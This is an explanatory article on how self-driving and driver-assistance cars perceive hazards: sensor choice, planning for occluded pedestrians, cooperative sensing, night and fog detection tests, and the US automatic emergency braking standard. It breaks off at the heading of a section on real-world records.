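A truck 2.5 metres wide and 100 metres away illustrates his remark about speed. With pixels of 0.03 degrees, its image is 47.7 pixels wide. A tenth of a second later, a car approaching at 33 metres per second is 3.3 metres closer, and the image is 49.4 pixels wide. An error of half a pixel in that growth changes the estimated speed by about 30%. Software can reduce the error by measuring over a longer period, but the car could be braking during that time.

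Waymo bases its case on its own experiments and its long record. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo's models perceived the road far better when trained with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed. This is the right kind of test because it changes only the sensors, but Waymo has not given any figures for it. Dmitri Dolgov, the company's co-chief executive, accepts that people drive with eyes alone and that cameras are a reasonable choice for driver assistance or for roughly human performance. In CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), he argues that a car meant to be much safer than a person will stop improving too early if its sensing is weak. He also said that lidar and radar work just as well when a car drives into a blinding sunset. That is fair for radar, but it overstates lidar's performance, because lidar has its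 own problems with sunlight and glare.

Both companies also cite the miles they have driven. Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors in 2026 that its robotaxis had covered 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents", and presented this as support for using cameras alone. A commentary quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026) objects that Tesla decides what counts as notable, and that the distance is less than 0.2% of what Waymo had driven without anyone at the wheel by March. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that the data make the need for all three sensors "clear", but it also credits detailed maps and a separate safety check on every planned path, so the company's overall record cannot show how much the lidar contributes.

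Tesla keeps to its position despite the physics because of cost. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* notes that the exact figures are commercially sensitive but that cameras are certainly cheaper than lidar. It adds that serving the US market with driverless taxis would take millions of vehicles. On the 2025 call, Musk said a Tesla costs a fifth to a quarter as much as a Waymo car. Cost is a serious argument against lidar but a much weaker one against radar.

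The critics are right about the physics of fog and darkness, and mostly right about glare. Radar gets through fog that stops visible light, and software cannot recover light that never reached the camera. This does not settle whether a car needs radar or lidar to be safe. A driver who runs into fog slows down, and a car with only cameras could do the same, or stop, though it would then be slower or unavailable in bad weather. To do so, it must detect in time that it can no longer see far enough, and NHTSA is now investigating whether Tesla's cars do this reliably.

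Adding sensors also does not solve the problem of interpreting what they detect. Weißenberg (2026), in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion*, an article in the German engineering newspaper VDI nachrichten, concludes that both cars that rely on cameras and cars that combine different sensors still fail to recognise unusual scenes reliably. The Uber car in Tempe had all three kinds of sensor, and its software still misjudged where the woman was going.

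## What a car can infer about what it cannot see

A car cannot see a child behind a parked van, even with extra sensors on board, but it can work out where someone might be hidden and how soon they could step into the road, and choose its speed accordingly. Designers have good reason to plan for hidden road users. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three collisions between driverless Waymo cars and road users who had been out of sight: a car behind a city bus in October 2023, a cyclist behind a delivery truck in February 2024, and a turning car behind an SUV in April 2024.

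### The hidden region

The hidden region is every part of the scene that no object fills and the car's sensors cannot reach. Software can find it on a map by drawing straight lines outwards from the sensor, stopping each line at the first solid object, and marking everything beyond as hidden.

Suppose a van is parked on the right and a car approaches from behind it, with the car's sensor 2 metres to the left of the van's side. The sensor's last clear line of sight passes the van's front left corner and slopes to the right across the space in front of it. When the car is 20 metres from that corner, the line moves 10 centimetres to the right for every metre beyond the van (2 ÷ 20), so someone a metre in front of the van is hidden until they are within 10 centimetres of stepping past its side. The visible strip a metre in front of the van widens to 40 centimetres when the car is 5 metres from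 the corner and to 1 metre when it is 2 metres away, so the car sees most of the space in front of the van only when it is too close to stop.

Moving sideways also helps. If the car shifts a metre further from the van, the strip becomes 50% wider at any given distance. The region hidden by a moving obstruction, such as a truck in the next lane, moves with it and can conceal a cyclist for many seconds.

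### The speed limit this implies

A car can stop for a hidden person only if the distance *d* at which they could first appear is at least its stopping distance. With speed *v*, reaction time *t* and braking rate *a*, as in the Williston calculation, this means

*d* ≥ *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Solving for the speed gives

*v* ≤ √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*

With a distance of 10 metres, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the limit is √(12.25 + 140) − 3.5, or about 8.8 metres per second (20 mph). The car travels 4.4 metres while reacting and 5.6 metres while braking. The table keeps the same braking rate and varies the distance and reaction time.

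| Reaction time | Person appears at 5 m | At 10 m | At 20 m | At 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 7.1 m/s (16 mph) | 10.5 m/s (24 mph) | 15.4 m/s (34 mph) | 22.3 m/s (50 mph) |
| 0.5 s | 5.6 m/s (12 mph) | 8.8 m/s (20 mph) | 13.6 m/s (30 mph) | 20.4 m/s (46 mph) |
| 1.0 s | 3.9 m/s (9 mph) | 6.7 m/s (15 mph) | 11.1 m/s (25 mph) | 17.7 m/s (40 mph) |

Quick reactions matter most when the car can't see far. Cutting the reaction time from 1 second to 0.2 seconds raises the safe speed by more than half when the car can see 10 metres ahead, but by only about a quarter when it can see 40 metres.

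At a bend or the crest of a hill, the road itself fixes the distance *d*. Beside a parked van, a person can step out when the car is at any distance, but if the car is very close it will have passed before they reach its path. The critical case is a person who reaches the path just as the car does. If the gap between the van and the car's path is *g*, and the person moves at speed *u*, they take *g*/*u* seconds to cross it. The car covers *vg*/*u* in that time, and putting this in place of *d* gives

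*v* ≤ 2*a*(*g*/*u* − *t*)

For a gap of 1.5 metres and a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, the limit is 8.0 metres per second (18 mph). It falls to 3.0 metres per second (7 mph) with a gap of 1 metre and rises to 18 metres per second (40 mph) with a gap of 2.5 metres, so leaving more room can help more than slowing down. A child running at 3 metres per second crosses the 1.5-metre gap in half a second, and the car spends all of that time reacting, so the formula gives a speed of zero.

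### Planning for someone who may not be there

The simplest way for a car to allow for hidden road users is to add an imaginary one, often called a phantom, at the edge of the blocked region. The planning software treats the phantom like any other road user. For example, *Motion Planning for Connected Automated Vehicles at Occluded Intersections With Infrastructure Sensors* (2021) places a virtual vehicle where the road goes out of view and assumes it is approaching at the speed limit. A phantom is one guess about who is hidden and how they will move, so a car that avoids it may still hit someone who behaves differently.

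A more thorough method is to compute everywhere a hidden road user could reach, which engineers call the reachable set. If a cyclist might be anywhere in a hidden stretch of road and can ride at up to 6 metres per second, two seconds later they could be anywhere in that stretch or within 12 metres of it. The car must be outside that area at that moment. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) divides the area around the car into grid cells and marks every cell that a hidden object could reach, rounding outwards so the set is never too small. An early planner of this kind, in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), prevented every collision in three simulated intersections.

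Nyberg and colleagues' planner accepts a movement only if the car could still make an emergency stop without entering the reachable set. They simulated a car aiming to cross a crest at 15 metres per second as its view shrank from 50 metres to 15. It could brake at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so by the formula above it had to slow to about 11.3 metres per second. A planner that accounted only for visible traffic kept its speed and could not stop for a stationary car beyond the crest. Adding a safety check to this planner prevented the collision, but also made the car brake hard when the road was clear. The full planner planned several steps ahead, so the car slowed gradually before the crest and needed no emergency braking. The simulation assumed that the car perfectly detected everything in view.

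A car can use phantoms or reachable sets without estimating how likely it is that someone is hidden from view. But a row of parked cars outside a school is more likely to hide a child at 8:30 in the morning than at midnight. In *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving*, Koç, Yurtsever and colleagues (2021) used the cars and people in view to estimate the chance that a pedestrian would emerge, and used that estimate to control the automated car's speed. In simulation, their controller was safer and more comfortable than several that imitated common driving styles. However, a car that drives faster because a pedestrian is unlikely will sometimes be unable to stop in time when one does emerge.

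A car can also use what it saw earlier. If a pedestrian walks behind a van, the software can keep track of where they might be, widening the area as time passes. A pedestrian moving at up to 2 metres per second could be up to 2 metres from where they disappeared after one second, and up to 6 metres away after three. Tracking can also rule people out. Suppose a bus hides a stretch of pavement that the car saw was empty one second earlier. Anyone there now must have come in from the edges and can be no more than 2 metres inside. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking Occluded Areas* (Wang, Burger and Stiller) compares this to how people reason about a street they know. *From Shadows to Safety* (Moller, Schwarzmeier and Betz, 2025) combines tracking with several kinds of phantom, but tests the result only in simulation.

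### What caution costs

In *OnCue*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how well planners cope with hidden road users. They took traffic recorded by Waymo's cars and inserted a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction at a chosen moment. For each encounter, they searched up to 1,316 braking and steering manoeuvres for one that would avoid a collision. The table covers 145 encounters in which they found no safe manoeuvre once the road user was in view, but found one that started earlier. It compares three versions of a simple rule-based planner and gives the median distance each covered in four seconds when the hidden road user was removed.

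| Hidden road user | Planner ignores hidden users | Planner adds virtual hidden users | Planner drives slower throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 100% collisions, 40.9 m | 23.7%, 17.1 m | 11.6%, 23.9 m |
| Cyclist | 100%, 42.8 m | 32.6%, 20.8 m | 21.2%, 24.1 m |
| Vehicle | 100%, 62.7 m | 16.0%, 49.3 m | 11.1%, 36.7 m |

The 100% figures mostly reflect the researchers' choice of encounters in which a planner that waits to see the hazard can't avoid a collision. The other columns are more informative. For pedestrians and cyclists, driving slower throughout led to fewer collisions than adding virtual road users, and the car also got further. For vehicles, adding virtual road users reduced the car's distance much less than driving slower did, but led to slightly more collisions.

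The cautious planners handled the encounters less well than their lower collision rates suggest. Ma and colleagues also counted successes, excluding runs in which the car arrived late or the pedestrian never set off. By that measure, the slower planner succeeded in only 6% of the pedestrian encounters, and the planner with virtual pedestrians succeeded in 10%. Some of the reduction in collisions therefore came from the car reaching the spot at a different time.

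They also examined 56 collisions that a more advanced planner avoided when it could see through the obstruction. In 35 of these, a search found a safe manoeuvre that was still available after the road user came into view. The search used the recorded future of the surrounding traffic, which a real car would not have. Even so, a blocked view can contribute to a collision that the car still had time to avoid.

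Planners can learn to respond better to hidden road users, but this can make them drive more slowly when there is no hazard. Ma and colleagues retrained a neural-network planner on examples of safe manoeuvres and tested it on new encounters in which a collision was still avoidable after the hazard appeared. It hit the hidden road user in 24% of them, compared with 78% for a version retrained only on ordinary driving. When there was no hazard, the distance it covered in eight seconds fell from 71 metres to 58.

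*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) measured how much extra caution about hidden pedestrians slows a car. In a driving simulator, pedestrians walked out from behind a parked truck at random moments. One controller braked whenever the estimated risk of a collision was above zero, while the paper's own controller braked only enough to keep the risk below a chosen limit. In one setting, with the limit at 10%, the paper's controller avoided a collision in 49 of 50 trials and took 26.9 seconds. The more cautious controller avoided a collision in all 50 but took 55.5 seconds, about twice as long. A difference of one collision is too small to show which controller is safer, and a 10% risk would be far too high on a real road.

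In the same experiment, a controller based on reachable sets was supposed to guarantee that the car would not collide, but it failed in 6% to 18% of trials across five settings. The researchers attributed some of these failures to an inaccurate model of how the car moved.

### When the worst case stops the car

Zhang, Steinhauser and colleagues warn in *Improved Occlusion Scenario Coverage with a POMDP-based Behavior Planner* that a car that always assumes the worst may be unable to move at all where much of its view is blocked. This is because, as the example of the running child showed, no speed above zero guarantees that the car can stop. Assuming that pedestrians run no faster than humanly possible helps little. Ma and colleagues capped the speed of their generated test pedestrians at 12.3 metres per second, Usain Bolt's peak, and a pedestrian that fast would cross a 1.5-metre gap in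 about an eighth of a second.

Designers therefore limit the behaviour the car must allow for. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which Mobileye's Amnon Shashua co-wrote, sets bounds on how hard other road users accelerate and brake, and aims to avoid rules that would make cars drive extremely slowly. Nyberg and colleagues assume that hidden road users obey traffic rules. Such limits let the car move, but the safety guarantee then covers only people who behave as assumed. Designers who plan for pedestrians walking at 1.4 metres per second knowingly exclude a running child.

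A car can also edge forward to see more. Suppose it is waiting to cross a road, with its sensor 4 metres behind the corner of a wall and 3 metres to one side of it. If the middle of the nearest traffic lane is 4 metres beyond the corner, the car can see 6 metres along that lane. After it creeps forward 3 metres, it can see 15. If its bumper is 2 metres ahead of the sensor, it is still about 2 metres short of the path of passing cars. According to *OcclusionCBF* (2026), some planners look for movements like this, which reveal a hidden area before the car enters it. In *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the car instead computes two paths, one for making progress and one for falling back to safety. Both begin with the same movement, so the car can wait for a better view before choosing between them. In the paper's simulated intersection, a planner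 that ignored the hidden area collided.

### Borrowing another point of view

A sensor on a lamp post or another car may have a clear view of someone hidden from the car that needs to stop. *CarlaNCAP* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) simulated braking tests from Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme for new cars, at an intersection with 12 roadside units. At speeds from 20 to 60 km/h, a car using only its own camera avoided a pedestrian who emerged from behind parked cars in 66% of runs. With data from either of the two best-placed units, it avoided the pedestrian every time. For a cyclist hidden by a wall, the share of runs in which it avoided a collision rose from about 33% to 100%.

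These gains depend on where the units point. Four of them faced the approach roads and did not help with the pedestrian. The simulation also allowed only 25 milliseconds for communication and processing, and a car at 60 km/h travels 1.7 metres in every extra tenth of a second. A real car must also reject faulty data. The planner in *Motion Planning for Connected Automated Vehicles at Occluded Intersections With Infrastructure Sensors* compares the roadside data with the car's own and relies on the car's sensors if the two differ significantly.

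Sharing between cars needs no roadside equipment, but it works well only when most cars take part. If only one other car can see the hidden person, both cars must be connected for the warning to get through. When 50% of all cars are connected, that happens 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5), and at 90% it happens 81% of the time. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation*, found a similar pattern when they scored the risk from hidden road users in recorded traffic. At a busy intersection in Changchun, China, the highest risks between vehicles stayed at 82% of their original level with 50% of vehicles connected, and at 42% with 90% connected. The researchers found that broadcasting warnings to unconnected cars as well would bring the benefits much sooner. They ignored communication delays, and their score measures exposure to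 risk rather than collisions.

Evidence about collisions is more modest. In a simulated benchmark, the shared-sensing system in *CoSel* (2026) collided on 32 of 85 routes, compared with 52 to 64 for four other shared-sensing systems. Some of those routes include a pedestrian who runs into the car from behind, which no view of the road ahead would prevent. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) estimates that shared sensing could cut collisions at an intersection used by automated cars from 7.67 a year to 3.32, but it assumes that collisions fall linearly as detection scores improve.

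In the traffic that Wang, Xie and colleagues studied, connecting every vehicle so that it could share what it saw removed almost all the risk at most sites, but about a quarter of the risk remained on a merging lane. Some vehicles there were hidden from all the others, so no other vehicle could report them.

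## Controlled tests of detectors and of production cars

Experimenters can change one condition, such as the light, while keeping most others the same, which crash investigators cannot do. This makes it much easier to tell what caused a failure. Some experimenters run detection software on recorded images and compare its output with hand-drawn labels. Others drive production cars at dummies on a test track. Because experimenters choose how often each condition appears, their results cannot show how often drivers would encounter it.

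### The same road by day and by night

Ordinary day and night recordings are hard to compare because the traffic changes along with the light. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *DarkDriving* by having a car steer itself along the same path twice, once in daylight and once after dark. It drove around a closed 69-acre test field in China, past parked cars that stayed in place. Software then paired day and night pictures taken within 5 centimetres of each other. Four people spent five hours each discarding bad pairs, such as those where a staff member appeared in the daytime picture. That left 9,538 pairs, in lighting that ranged from no street lamps to the high beams of a parked car.

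The researchers used the pairs to test a popular remedy for darkness, which is to brighten the image before the detector processes it. Multiplying every pixel value by ten would also multiply the noise by ten. But a neural network trained on matched pairs can learn what a dark patch usually looks like by day and fill it in accordingly.

The table gives average precision, which is the mean average precision (mAP) score for one type of object, here cars. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between the software's box and the hand-drawn box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The first column of scores is for a standard detector trained on everyday photographs, and the second is for the same detector after further training on daytime pictures from the test field.

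| Night picture given to the detector | Standard detector | After training on daytime pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.316 | 0.166 |
| Brightened by CLIP-LIT | 0.309 | 0.183 |
| Brightened by EnlightenGAN | 0.291 | 0.093 |
| Brightened by LightTheNight | 0.227 | 0.141 |
| Brightened by Retinexformer | 0.173 | 0.215 |
| Brightened by LLFormer | 0.161 | 0.167 |
| Brightened by SNR-Aware | 0.363 | 0.550 |

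Five of the six methods made the standard detector worse. Retinexformer's pictures were the second closest to the real daytime ones, pixel by pixel, yet it cut the detector's score almost in half. A picture can match the daytime one well on average and still lose the fine edges that a detector relies on. Shrinking the pictures may also have caused some of the loss. The brightening networks worked on pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, about a nineteenth of the pixels the camera recorded, and a distant car covers few pixels even at full resolution.

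The second column is more worrying for anyone who trains mainly on daytime data. Further training on daytime pictures of the same field roughly halved the detector's score there at night. The researchers had deliberately left night pictures out of this training, which made darkness an unmodelled condition. SNR-Aware then raised the score to 0.550, the best in the table, presumably because it made night pictures resemble the daytime ones the detector had been trained on. The experiment did not test whether training the detector on night pictures would work as well, which a carmaker would want to know.

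It also lacks a daytime score for the same scenes, so the table shows the effect of brightening but not how much darkness had lowered the score. The car drove at about 9 mph to keep the pictures sharp, and its camera took fewer frames per second at night to allow longer exposures. At 60 mph, the same exposure would blur nearby objects almost seven times as much.

Wang and colleagues also tested brightening methods on nuScenes, a public data set recorded on real roads, where the detector had to place objects in three dimensions. A detector that used only cameras scored 0.134 at night, and the best brightening method, LightTheNight, raised this to 0.176. A detector that combined cameras with radar scored 0.435 without brightening. The two detectors differ in more than their sensors, so radar may not account for the whole difference, but no brightening method came close to matching the second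 detector. LightTheNight was trained on nuScenes this time, and it had made the standard detector worse on the test field, so a brightening method's success on one set of pictures seems to be a poor guide to how it will do on another.

### Cameras, lidar and both together

*WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle and colleagues, 2026) more directly measures what each sensor contributes, by recording all of them at once and training a separate detector for each. The recordings come from a German motorway work zone, on a corridor 6 to 7 km long where traffic crossed over to the other carriageway. A car with six cameras and a 128-beam lidar covered 19.3 km by day and, about a week later, 12.7 km by night.

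| Detector | mAP by day | mAP at night | Position error by day | Position error at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.21 m | 0.14 m |
| Cameras only | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.87 m | 0.87 m |
| Cameras and lidar | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.23 m | 0.22 m |

Xie and colleagues warn against comparing scores across the rows and concluding that lidar works slightly better in the dark. They left buses, motorcycles and pedestrians out of the night scores because the night recordings contain too few of them (only two pedestrians), and dropping rare, difficult objects changes the average. They also trained separate detectors for day and night.

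Comparing detectors within a column is safer, because all three were tested on the same scenes. The camera detector scored about half as much as the lidar detector by day and a little less than half at night, so most of its disadvantage was already present in daylight. That disadvantage seems to come from errors in judging distance. By day, the camera detector misplaced the objects it found by 0.87 metres on average, about four times the lidar detector's error and a quarter of the width of an ordinary motorway lane.

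At first, adding cameras to the lidar barely improved detection. Xie and colleagues suggest that a dense lidar already describes large, rigid objects such as trucks and barriers well enough. But the camera half of the system had apparently also had too few training examples. After they trained on more data, from ordinary driving and from a simulator, the combined detector reached 0.83 by day, compared with the lidar's 0.79, and the two were nearly level at night.

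The detectors' training data affected their scores more than the time of day did. The researchers also trained all three detectors on a general driving data set with a similar arrangement of sensors, then tested them in the work zone. By day, the lidar detector's score fell from 0.76 to 0.45 and the camera detector's from 0.37 to 0.11. The combined detector did worst, falling from 0.75 to 0.08, so having two kinds of sensor gave no protection here. Road works were an unmodelled condition for these detectors, although carmakers know that cars will encounter them.

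All of this evidence comes from a single stretch of motorway. The sensor comparison is probably sound for large objects at a work zone, but it doesn't apply to pedestrians after dark.

### Turning lidar into pictures

Lidar needs no outside light, but some of the newest driving software uses vision-language models, which take camera images as input and answer questions about them in words. These models are trained on vast numbers of captioned photographs, and no collection of lidar scans is as large. Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVision*, therefore trained a network to turn a lidar scan into an image resembling a daytime photograph. Their system measures the average brightness of the camera image on a scale from 0 to 1. It uses the camera image above 0.35, the lidar-generated image below 0.15, and a blend of the two in between.

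Kirchner and colleagues put 400 questions about real nuScenes scenes to two models, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.6, without extra training. Some questions asked how many objects posed a danger, such as a vehicle close ahead. At night, the lidar pictures raised the share of correct answers to these questions from 53.3% to 66.7% for Qwen2-VL and from 57.8% to 73.3% for LLaVA-1.6. These gains may be less reliable than they look, because every night score reported for this type of question is a multiple of 1/45, which suggests that there were only 45 questions. If so, Qwen2-VL gave six more correct answers and LLaVA-1.6 gave seven more.

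Scores for identifying objects fell slightly, from 74.7% to 73.1% and from 57.7% to 53.8%. This is to be expected, because a lidar scan has no colour and the network has to invent it. Invented detail may be enough to show that something is in the road but not enough to tell a van from a truck. The method of blending also mattered. When the researchers mixed the two images pixel by pixel, instead of using one balance for the whole picture, Qwen2-VL's score on dangerous objects fell to 44.4%, below its result with the camera alone.

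In a second experiment, they connected a real car on a test bench to a simulated night drive. The car had to approach a slower vehicle and follow it at 10 metres. With pictures made from lidar, it braked smoothly and settled at about that distance, even when it started out 10 metres per second faster than the other vehicle. With night camera images, it left its lane before it got near the other vehicle. The lidar pictures clearly worked better than the camera in the dark, but this is a weak argument for making pictures, since a lidar measures the distance to the vehicle ahead directly.

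### Fog, low sun and a half-hidden sign

Few tests vary the weather and the degree of occlusion together, because testers can't schedule fog. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used a simulator. They drove a virtual car towards a stop sign at 30 mph while varying cloud, rain, fog, and the height and direction of the sun. Each of these five variables took three values and the sign appeared in four settings, which makes 972 combinations (3⁵ × 4).

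The sign was in plain view in one setting, while an ambulance hid a small part of it in another and a larger part in a third. In the setting that the researchers rank as hardest, a fire engine stood behind the sign rather than in front of it and camouflaged it. That is closer to the white trailer against a bright sky in the Tesla collision than to a child hidden behind a van.

Five detectors processed each approach to a stop sign. An approach passed if their average confidence that the sign was a stop sign reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres away, roughly the distance it needs for a comfortable stop on a dry road. This rule is demanding because one detector's miss can fail an approach. If four detectors report 0.9 and the fifth misses the sign, the average is 0.72 and the approach fails, although a car with any one of the first four would have stopped.

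Fog and low light impaired detection the most, and the detectors had more trouble with signs that were farther away. For YOLOv8, a widely used detector whose results the researchers present in detail, confidence fell as the fog thickened in all four settings. Its output was most erratic in the thickest fog in that round of tests, with the sun 10 degrees below the horizon. An obstruction delayed recognition, which can be as serious as preventing it. At 30 mph, a half-second delay uses up 6.7 metres of the distance available for stopping.

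By the researchers' formula, a car at 30 mph needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt, but they used the dry-road distance as the limit in every run. A detector could therefore pass in the rain by recognising the sign at about half the distance the car would need to stop.

Camera detectors also tend to score higher in simulated scenes than in real ones. In the work-zone study, a camera detector trained and tested in the same simulator, CARLA, reached an mAP of 0.56, compared with 0.37 for one trained and tested on real daytime images. But Vassilev and colleagues checked their findings with a small number of real drives and saw the same kind of deterioration. Their ranking of conditions by harm is therefore more believable than any particular distance or score. A stop sign, which is flat and always the same shape, is also easier to detect than a half-hidden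 pedestrian, whose shape changes with every step.

### Dummies in the dark

Tests of whole cars also cover factors that recorded images leave out, such as the brakes, the delay before they act, and how much certainty the designers require before the software brakes. NHTSA ran such tests for crossing-path collisions after the Williston crash, and both cars failed them in daylight. Tests of pedestrian braking after dark have a longer history.

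In 2019 the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motorists' organisation, tested the pedestrian-detection systems of four mid-size cars. At 20 mph in daylight, the cars avoided an adult dummy crossing the road in 40% of runs. When a child dummy darted out from between two parked cars, they hit it in 89% of runs. AAA found the systems ineffective at night. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, began rating cars on night tests at speeds from 12 to 37 mph. Four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, and 12 earned the lowest rating or no credit. Euro NCAP has run some of its pedestrian tests at night since 2018, but its star rating also depends on how well a car protects people in a crash, so a buyer cannot tell from the stars how well a car brakes in the dark.

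In January 2025 IIHS published tests of three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, each driven at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing a dark road. The testers varied the dummy's clothes and the street lighting. The Subaru hit the dummy only once, while the Honda and the Mazda each hit it in more than 80% of runs. When the dummy wore reflective strips like those on a road worker's jacket, the Honda did not slow down at all.

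Reflective strips send a headlight's beam straight back towards the car, and on moving arms and legs they help a human driver recognise a person at once. To a camera, the same strips may look like a few very bright bars with darkness between them. If the software was trained on few images of people who look like that, it may not recognise the bars as a person. This explanation is plausible, but IIHS could observe only how the cars behaved, not what their software registered. The test does show that clothing made the difference, since the dummy, the speed and the road stayed the same, and that the failure was avoidable, since the Subaru performed well.

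Darkness is more dangerous at higher speeds because a car needs more distance to stop. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs 14.5 metres to stop from 25 mph and 39 metres from 45 mph. At 45 mph it must therefore detect a pedestrian 2.7 times as far away. Headlamp light spreads out with distance, so at that range the pedestrian is lit about a seventh as strongly (1 ÷ 2.7²), and also fills about a seventh as many of the camera's pixels. Low beams light distant pedestrians even less because they point downwards to avoid dazzling other drivers.

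*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, an NHTSA press release of 24 November 2026, gives the newest results. In preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year had trouble "consistently avoiding contact in high-speed and low-light scenarios". The release does not say how many cars NHTSA tested or how often they hit something, so it confirms that the problem persists but does not show how much cars have improved since 2019.

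### The US braking standard

NHTSA ran those tests for its consumer ratings, but it has also written a night test into law as part of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), the AEB rule it adopted in May 2024. The rule covers new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds. As the law firm Nelson Mullins summarises it in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. The brakes must also act at speeds up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and 45 mph for a pedestrian, though at these higher speeds they may only soften the collision, according to Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*.

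The standard defines darkness as no more than 0.2 lux, about the light of a full moon and a ten-thousandth of the minimum for its daylight tests. In the dark, the car has to detect the dummy using its own headlights, on low beam and on high beam. Another test, in which a child dummy runs out from behind parked cars, is run only in daylight, so no required test combines darkness with a blocked view.

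When NHTSA adopted the rule, it projected that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year and, according to Nelson Mullins, prevent more than 24,000 injuries. The deadline has been in dispute almost ever since. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), an amendment published that November, NHTSA turned down a request to reconsider the rule and kept the deadline of 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. In January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), which represents carmakers, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule.

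On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to 1 September 2031 and the small-manufacturer deadline to 1 September 2032. The proposal is not yet final, and the public has 60 days to comment once it appears in the Federal Register. NHTSA is also asking for data on whether carmakers can meet the requirements and on the danger of unexpected braking. It proposes new procedures to check that a system can detect its own malfunctions and warn the driver. These would help with a broken sensor but might not catch a camera that gets too little light on a dark road, because that camera may be working as designed.

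NHTSA had planned to add pedestrian braking to its New Car Assessment Program, which rates cars for consumers, starting with the 2026 model year. In September 2025 it postponed this to the 2027 model year (NHTSA, 2025).

The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, defended the longer deadline by saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". But Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), which Perez quotes, calls the change "an unnecessary delay". The group finds the delay especially puzzling because the same government is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

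NHTSA's test results do not settle this argument. If current cars fail in the dark, carmakers may need more time, but a standard that every car already met would not make anyone safer. How long a delay should be depends on how far the cars fall short. A car that touches the dummy only at the highest test speed may need new software, while one that fails at 25 mph may need different sensors, and NHTSA has not published the figures needed to distinguish these cases. If the agency's projection is right, each year of delay could result in 360 or more additional deaths, although there would be fewer if carmakers improved their cars before the deadline.

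### Where detectors and cars disagree

The work-zone detectors that used lidar scored about as well at night as by day, while NHTSA reports that production cars still struggle in low light. These findings are compatible because few cars on sale carry a 128-beam lidar, and most rely on cameras with or without radar. The targets also differ, since NHTSA's standard requires cars to detect pedestrians at night, while Xie and colleagues had to leave pedestrians and some other objects out of their night scores.

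A more basic reason why a detector's score poorly predicts whether a car will stop is that the score counts successes over thousands of separate pictures, while a car approaching a pedestrian takes many pictures of the same person and needs to detect them in only some. Suppose a camera takes 20 pictures in the two seconds when braking would still help, and the car brakes after three detections in a row. A detector that finds the pedestrian in only 60% of pictures, with its misses scattered at random, would still trigger the brakes in about 93% of approaches. Suppose a second detector finds 95% of pedestrians in every picture of them and never finds the other 5%, perhaps because of what they are wearing. It would trigger the brakes in 95% of approaches, which makes it hardly any safer than the first detector despite its much higher score.

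Misses in real life are rarely random, since a pedestrian's dark coat stays dark throughout the car's approach. A benchmark that gave results for each approach, as well as each picture, would show whether a detector keeps missing the same people. Vassilev and colleagues come close to this by tracking the detector's confidence as the car nears the sign.

The path-planning tests in the work-zone study also show a gap between how well a car sees and how well it drives. Xie and colleagues ran two planning programs on the recorded drives and compared the planned paths with the route the car had taken. One program's average error grew by half at night, from 0.62 to 0.94 metres. The share of moments when its planned path would have hit something rose only from 1.87% to 2.16%, and was slightly lower at night when the researchers looked only at the point two seconds ahead. Traffic differed between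 the two drives, so this does not show that darkness is harmless, but a less accurate plan does not always lead to a collision, particularly when there is room to spare.

Both kinds of test show that software detects objects differently from people. Five of the six brightening methods made cars harder for the standard detector to find, and reflective strips that help drivers see road workers made a dummy invisible to at least one car's braking system. An engineer who judges a scene by eye can therefore overestimate or underestimate what the car will detect.

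Neither kind of test measures performance on objects its designers left out. The night scores from the test field cover only cars, and those from the work zone exclude buses, motorcycles and pedestrians. A gap in FMVSS 127 matters more for the Williston crash. According to Nelson Mullins, the lead vehicle in its tests is always in the same lane as the car behind it and faces the same way. A car could pass every test, by day and by night, and still not brake for a truck crossing its path.

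## What records of cars in use show

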